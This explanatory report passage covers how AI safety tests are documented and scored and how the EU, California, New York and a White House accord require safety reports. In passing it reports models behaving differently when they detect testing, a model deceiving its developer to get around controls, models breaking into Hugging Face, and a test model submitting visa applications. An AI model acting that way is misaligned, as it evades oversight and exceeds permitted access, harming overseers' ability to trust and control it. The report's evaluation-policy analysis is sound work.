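xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it, arguing that the required disclosures would take its trade secrets and compel it to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued, and xAI appealed. California replied that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard the appeal on November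 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, so the dispute over trade secrets could continue whichever side wins. Meanwhile, xAI has published EU summaries for two of its models.

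## What a safety-evaluation template records

A safety-evaluation template lists what an evaluator should record about each test of whether a model will help someone cause harm. Developers have to run these tests because dataset logs and public summaries of training data don't show whether a model will help. The test results mean little without a record of how developers got them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed template for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives broader advice. It is part of a series by an international network of government AI evaluators.

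The table combines their main fields. The example entries are for the customer-service firm with the fine-tuning log. The firm is now considering letting customers use Assistant 1.3 directly.

| Field | What the evaluator records | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threshold | Who might cause which harm, and the result that would count as worrying | A customer obtains another person's order details. The firm will release the assistant only if it can rule out a rate of 1% or more |
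| Model and safeguards | The exact version, and which filters and other protections were on | Assistant 1.3, with the output filter off |
| Tasks | The number, type and source of the questions, with an example | 300 different requests, written by two support staff |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, time and effort that went into drawing out the behaviour | The usual instructions and a test database; staff spent three days looking for persuasive wordings |
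| Scoring | Who or what judged the answers, and how often they were wrong | A language model, which staff checked on a sample |
| Baseline | How people or other models did on the same tasks | New support staff, who answered the same requests |
| Trials and uncertainty | How often the evaluator ran each task, and the margin of error | One answer per request; 95% confidence limit |
| Evaluator | Who ran the test, and their interest in the result | The firm's own staff, who also built the assistant |
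| Omissions | What the evaluator left out, and why | The most persuasive wordings, which customers could copy |

### Fields that change the meaning of a score

Evaluators should set the threshold before they see the results, or they may be tempted to explain away a bad result. Many tests give strong evidence in only one direction. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill, because choosing an answer is easier than helping with a real experiment.

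McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The first test shows roughly the answers an ordinary user would get, and the second shows those an attacker might get after defeating the safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards did better.

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's full ability. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which tools, better prompting and supporting software could each make a model perform comparably to significantly larger ones. They therefore want developers to report the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the limits on time or text, and any fine-tuning done for the test.

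The answer format can also affect the results. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test that required them to pick one answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format had hidden an improvement from o1 to o3.

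Reed and colleagues give another example of a missing baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

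### No harmful answers in 300 trials

Suppose Assistant 1.3 refuses all 300 of the firm's requests. Its true rate of disclosure could still be above zero. If the assistant discloses an order with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no disclosures in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

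Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after *n* independent trials without a harmful answer is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/300, or 1%, so the firm has only just met its own threshold. If customers made 100,000 such requests in a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 disclosures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials.

The calculation depends on the trials being independent. If the staff had written only 30 requests and sent each one ten times, and the assistant always treated the same request the same way, the firm would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of about 10%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who finds a wording the staff never thought of.

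Uncertainty also matters when scores are well above zero. ISED points out that if one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, the second may not be better, because the scores' confidence intervals overlap. According to NIST's *New Report*, common ways of analysing and reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

### A scorer that misses harmful answers

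Evaluators often use a language model to score answers because people are slow and expensive. Suppose the firm also tests Assistant 1.0, and the scorer flags 40 of 1,000 answers as disclosures, a rate of 4%. Staff then find that the scorer misses 20% of disclosures but never flags a harmless answer. The 40 flagged answers are therefore 80% of the real total:

true rate = measured rate / (1 − miss rate) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05.

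If a scorer flags 4% of 1,000 answers, misses 20% of disclosures and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 5%, or 50 disclosures. If it also flags 1% of harmless answers, the true rate is (0.04 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.01), or about 3.8%. Readers need both error rates to know whether a published figure is too low or too high.

The same scorer weakens the clean result for Assistant 1.3. If it catches only 80% of disclosures, the upper limit on the disclosure rate after 300 trials rises from 1% to about 1.2%. To rule out a rate of 1%, the firm would then need about 375 trials with no flagged answers.

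A scorer can have a high rate of agreement with human reviewers and still miss every harmful answer. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a scorer that labels every answer harmless will agree with the reviewers 95% of the time. The reviewers also have to read answers that the scorer passed, since checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses. McCaslin and colleagues point out that automated graders can also recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably.

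### STREAM and its scores for real reports

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. No single test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only if people graded the answers and others only if a model did.

The group on interpretation covers information that a reader could not infer from the scores. Developers should say how long their safety team had to consider the results before release, whether its members disagreed, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They should also predict how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it.

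Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. For a human baseline, for example, a developer earns half a point for giving the number of participants and their qualifications, and a full point for also explaining how it recruited them. The information must be in the model report itself, so a link to the paper that introduced the test earns no points. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form, with one part for details common to all the tests and another to repeat for each test.

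The score measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could run a useless test, describe it completely and get full marks.

McCaslin and colleagues intended STREAM for both developers writing reports and outsiders judging them. Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

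Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one company, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. None met the remaining seven. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. For instance, Anthropic had a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. With so few questions, a score of 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

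These scores are a poor guide to current practice. The companies released all three reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Scoring also required judgement, although the researchers discussed each score as a group and let the companies object.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. It leaves out red-teaming (adversarial testing) and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. NAAIMES (2026), the network to which ISED's post belongs, also excludes red-teaming from its best-practice document, along with tests of AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft voluntary guidance for benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST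 AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

Developers therefore have the most guidance on the tests that are easiest to standardise. The longest part of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is about alignment, which STREAM does not cover.

### Evaluation cards and shared formats

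*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page card that developers would publish with a model. The card lists the languages and the types of input and output the developer tested, then each test with its metric, score and prompt style. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have their own sections.

The researchers filled in sample cards from published documents. The card for a version of OLMo 2, an open model, lists nine capability tests but only one safety score, 80.6, and doesn't name the metric. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, the sections on safety and outside assessments contain only "N.A", which at least lets readers see that the information is missing.

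Model cards are of limited use for comparing many models if every tester saves results in a different format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared file format with five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and, optionally, every question and answer. The file records unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default.

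Test settings can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Testers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge test because they used different testing software. The shared format keeps both scores and shows where each came from.

Individual answers can reveal faults that an average score hides. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that the official answers from one model, Pythia, were blank on a reasoning test and had all scored zero. Someone who saw only the average would have thought the model was bad at reasoning. On a safety test, a scorer would probably count a blank answer as harmless, so the same fault would make the model look safe.

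Researchers, benchmark creators and leaderboard operators can contribute files. The collection has about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website built on this collection and is separate from the similarly named EvalCards. For each result, the site shows whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others. It does not give grades. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while policymakers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

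Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, developers had supplied virtually none of the basic settings, while outsiders had supplied 16.6%. These figures may exaggerate how much developers conceal, since a setting could be in a document the software did not read.

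For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely check one source against another. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of agent benchmarks but only 0.8% of safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance, because the collection draws on public results and probably omits most of the private tests in system cards. The EvalEval Coalition's *All guides* advises developers not to expect self-reported numbers alone to convince careful readers.

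### Logs from testing software

People who fill in templates by hand can forget a setting or copy the wrong one, but testing software can record the settings as it runs. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for testing language models, automatically logs every test.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, an evaluation log records the task, model, date, settings and amount of text processed. It also records each question with the model's answer, the target answer and the score, and whether the run finished or failed. Testers can turn on refusal warnings, which help them notice when a model scored low on a dangerous task because it refused rather than because it lacked the ability. They can also export the settings to a file and use it to repeat the test.

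Inspect would give the firm accurate entries for the model, tasks, prompts, tools and number of trials. The firm would have to write the rest itself, including the harm, the threshold and its own interest in the result. It would also have to measure the scorer's error rates, because the log doesn't show whether the scores are right.

If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score, the editor's name and the reason for the change. This helps honest testers explain their corrections, but dishonest ones can still change the file in other ways. An evaluator could guard against this by giving an outsider a hash of the log as soon as the test ends.

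Other groups have built tools that read these logs. Batzner and colleagues' tool converts them to the shared format, and Transluce's analysis tool, Docent, imports them. A log can be several gigabytes, so an outside reviewer would need such software to search one.

### Why results from different laboratories are hard to compare

In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released models within about a week of each other. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) explain in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that they made the Free Systems trading cards to help readers compare such models. They collected 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, as well as release pages and evaluation reports.

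Some laboratories had published dozens of numerical results and others only a handful. Many tests were specific to one laboratory, often because it had designed them for risks that older tests no longer captured. Even when two laboratories used the same test, they might have chosen different tasks from it, given the model different supporting software, or allowed different amounts of reasoning time.

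Such choices can greatly change how safe a model looks. Suppose one laboratory asks its model each question once and gets harmful answers to 2% of the questions. Another asks its model each question ten times, counts a failure if any answer is harmful, and reports 6%. If the attempts are independent and the questions equally difficult, the second model gives a harmful answer only about 0.6% of the time, but on a uniform card it would look three times as dangerous as the first.

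Campsie and colleagues also found that many scores were clustered near the maximum. The Free Systems card for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, so a better model would have almost no room to score higher. Developers can switch to harder tests, but then they can't compare the new scores with those of earlier models.

Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic has acknowledged that this reduces confidence in its own results. A template can include a field for signs that a model detected the test, but this information cannot correct the score.

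The trading cards make the documents easier to browse, but they don't make the underlying numbers comparable. For that, laboratories would have to agree on a common procedure, or one outside evaluator would have to test every model the same way.

### Details that could help attackers or spoil the test

If developers published every prompt that defeated a model's safeguards, attackers could use those prompts. Test questions about weapons may also contain dangerous information. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators made and checked such material, perhaps with artificial examples, and sharing the material itself only with developers and trusted bodies.

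Even harmless test questions can lose their value once they are public, because later models may train on them. A high score could then reflect memory rather than ability. ISED recommends keeping a large part of each test private, since developers could also use the published part to generate similar training examples. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones before. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST is starting a programme of tests on data that models have not seen, initially for models that process both images and text.

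McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and the body confirms what it saw. They also accept example questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

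Outside review only works if the reviewers have the expertise, time and independence to find mistakes. The public also has to trust their conclusion, so their statement should specify what they examined. For example, "We reviewed the elicitation" could mean that they reran the test or that they read a two-page summary.

Secrecy is a weak excuse for many of the gaps in published reports. An attacker gains little from knowing how many trials an evaluator ran, how well human experts scored, or how often the scorer was wrong. Reed and colleagues found that developers could fill some gaps by copying a few facts from the paper that introduced the test.

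## Safety reports that laws and codes require

The EU and California require developers of the most powerful models to report on severe risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. Six American companies have also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The laws and commitments all let developers choose most of the tests, and no law requires developers to use STREAM or any other template for safety tests.

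### The EU's Safety and Security chapter

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice applies only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 73-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall below this threshold, but a model trained with ten times as much compute would be above it.

A provider that signs the chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risks in general. It then writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model, or one report for several closely related models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the work that the report has to describe:

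1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, estimating how likely and how severe the harm is, and monitoring the model after release.
3. Compare the results with the company's criteria for acceptable risk, and decide whether to go ahead.
4. Add safeguards, and protect the model against theft, so that the risks stay acceptable.

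Each company writes its own criteria in step 3, so two companies could get the same test results and reach opposite decisions. Both could still describe their reasoning accurately in their Model Reports.

An appendix to the chapter requires both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators to test the model. A company may skip the independent tests if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

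The company sends the Model Report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can deliver the full version up to 15 working days late. It must update the report if new evidence undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company must also repeat the risk assessment before significantly updating a model.

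A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. This reporting commitment covers the "entire model lifecycle", which could include a breach during testing, although lawyers dispute whether the Act itself applies to models that are not yet on the market.

Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies must still write Model Reports, but may include less detail where their size makes this necessary. This concession probably helps few companies, since training a model above the threshold is expensive.

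The Commission can now fine companies that breach the Act's underlying duties, though breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. CSET judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *SB 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes fine-tuning, so a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would be covered. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

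A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

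The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework, but may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore hold a company to its own commitments, although vague commitments are easier to meet.

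Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently say so and still comply.

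Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a public-records request.

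The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from the theft or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This definition might not have required OpenAI to report that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

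The attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

### What SB 53 adds to a system card

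A developer can comply with SB 53 by putting the required information in its system card instead of writing a separate report. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 could serve this purpose. Its chapters on weapons risks and alignment are far longer than the required summaries, and the card also has a chapter on the model's possible welfare, which the law does not require.

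The card is weaker on intended uses, one of the simplest items. SB 53 lists these separately from restrictions on use, but Anthropic's card only links to a policy that consists mostly of restrictions. Under a strict reading of the law, Anthropic would have to state the intended uses somewhere else.

Anthropic would probably have published a similar card anyway. It released a report on Claude Opus 4, including tests for weapons risks, months before California's governor signed SB 53. Legislators knew leading companies already published safety frameworks, but wrote in the law's findings that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

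SB 53 should matter more when a company would rather publish its report late or not at all. In 2025, Google published late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1. The California law now requires the report by release day and defines a frontier model by its training compute, so companies can no longer decide for themselves which models count. But the report does not have to include the training compute. If a company publishes no report and says its model is below the threshold, outsiders can check that only by estimating the compute.

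### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. But she objected to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

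The original Act covered developers based on how much they spent on computing. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says lawmakers agreed to replace this test with a $500 million revenue threshold. As in California, smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover companies based in California.

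Large developers will have to publish a framework for managing severe risks and follow it. The law firm Davis Polk says developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. These will go to the state, where a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department can write further rules, so it could eventually add some of the detail that Hochul found missing.

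New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty for a first violation as $1 million. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports.

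### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, either by replacing them with a federal rule or by forbidding them, and President Trump wants it to do so for AI. On December 11, 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

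In 2026 the White House proposed a national policy framework that would pre-empt state AI laws. It was still a proposal in July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that at the end of September Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, SB 53 will remain in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on schedule.

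### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's term for AI, has no compute or revenue threshold. It covers the companies that signed it on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

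- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", after several had disclosed such incidents.

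The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

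A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. The published commitments set no deadline for finishing the audit and do not require anyone to release the findings. The auditors will also have to do roughly what Trump told reporters was very hard for someone from outside, which is to examine such complex models.

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

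In October, the government's AI task force separately told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The directive came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Rogue behaviour is a much broader category than California's critical safety incidents, but the task force has no new rules to back up its demand. Its leaders are building a reporting system and have until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, based on the 120-day period described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

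### What the public can read

Outsiders will see only part of what developers write under these rules.

| Instrument | Published | Given to officials or kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU Safety and Security chapter | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary | The full framework, Model Reports and incident reports |
| SB 53 | The framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
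| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The framework | Disclosures and incident reports filed with the state |
| White House accord | A timetable for technical controls | Reports from the internal team and the auditor to the board committee |

California allows developers to redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then check whether the redactions were justified.

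### Who chooses the tests

Critics object that developers choose the tests, run most of them and write the reports. The open letter urging the EU to verify companies' test results made this point about the Code's most demanding duties. Alex Pascal, the director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, as Duball reported after the companies signed the accord.

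Legislators and code drafters reply that testing methods change too quickly to fix in law. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, which would have set measurable targets, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The final Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, a standard that rises as methods improve. California's legislators called the frontier "rapidly evolving", and the state will review the law's definitions every year.

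The drafters are right about individual tests. If a law had required a test on which leading models now score close to the maximum, the results would barely help regulators tell which of two such models was more capable. The drafters' argument is less convincing for the basic facts that almost any test report needs, such as the number of trials and the scorer's error rate, because legislators could require those without naming any test.

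The speed of change also doesn't explain why a developer should check its own work, since an outside auditor could use whatever methods are current. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have subjected risk assessments to third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Early proposals for what became SB 53 also included outside audits, but legislators dropped them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The White House accord calls for audits again, but without legal force, and it leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

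## How smaller developers use the templates

The EU requires safety reports only for models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and California only for those that took more than 10²⁶. Few small developers can afford that much computation. The EU's basic documentation duties begin at about 10²³ FLOP, which a start-up or a university consortium can afford. How much a small developer has to write depends mainly on whether it trains its own model, fine-tunes someone else's, or only builds software that sends requests to another company's model through an API.

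| What the developer does | Documents the EU requires about the model | Who is likely to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | The AI Office, and firms that build on the model |
| Fine-tunes someone else's model | Usually none | Business customers |
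| Builds on an API | None | Business customers |

### Small teams that train a model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), a model with 8 billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 2 trillion tokens, and one with 1 billion after about 17 trillion. A model trained with less compute can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Models that can only transcribe speech are excluded, however much compute their training took.

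The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because the models below 10²³ FLOP on its list came from academics and non-profits that had trained them only for research. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

A developer that gives a model away in the course of a commercial activity is still bound by the duties. If a team uploads its model to Hugging Face, the team is the provider, not Hugging Face. When several organisations jointly have a model developed, the coordinator is usually the provider, so a consortium should decide early who will keep the records.

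### Firms that build on an API

A firm that uses a model only through an API does not have to document the model, but it is responsible for its own product. If it launches a chatbot, it must make sure users know they are talking to software, unless that is obvious. If the product is high-risk, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm will also need a full technical file. That duty begins on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown.

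How a firm describes its product in its own documents can decide whether the product is high-risk. Under draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026, a firm that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses is treated as intending them. Mayer Brown advises businesses to account for this in their technical and marketing materials. A precise statement of intended use may therefore save a small firm far more work than it takes to write.

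Customers will have a legal reason to question their suppliers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier of its AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act, and the omnibus added fines for breaches. A small firm that sells a fine-tuned model to a recruitment-software company can expect detailed questions about its data and tests.

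A firm can also become the provider of a model it never trained. If a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, and a firm builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the European Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document training it knows nothing about. It can avoid this by checking the model's licence for such a restriction before building the product.

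### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The omnibus did not change the articles they interpret.

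Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm makes three passes over 50 million tokens, about eight times as much text as the customer-service firm used for its first assistant.

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- threshold: a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 50 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

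The fine-tuning takes a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and the firm would need about 33,000 times as much to reach the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the difference in compute depends only on the number of tokens, and the firm would have to train on 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in five hours but would take 19 years to reach the threshold.

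If a developer does not disclose how much compute it used and the firm cannot estimate the figure, the firm uses a third of a legal threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is much stricter than the true threshold for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the firm would still be below it by a factor of more than 4,000. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵, a figure under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

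Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and got harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Someone could also use a small dataset to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Neither change would require close to a third of the original compute, so whoever made it would probably not have to give the AI Office any documents about the model.

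Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reads the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case judgement of what counts as a significant change, so the European Commission could in principle treat a small but drastic modification as a new model. In practice, a firm below the compute threshold could point to the Commission's own FAQ, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

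The Commission chose compute because firms can estimate it fairly easily. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since fine-tuning a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute. A test based on behaviour would catch more of the changes that matter, but every fine-tuner would have to run a broad set of evaluations to find out whether the law applied. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects more to do so as firms use more compute.

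Many firms fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API and never hold the weights. Whether the firm or the developer counts as the modifier depends on the facts of each case. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would usually favor treating the developer as the modifier.

A firm that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes. Its technical documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary cover the data it added. Oliver and Bommasani limit a modifier's commitments under the Code of Practice in the same way. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The firm must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

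### The open-source exemption

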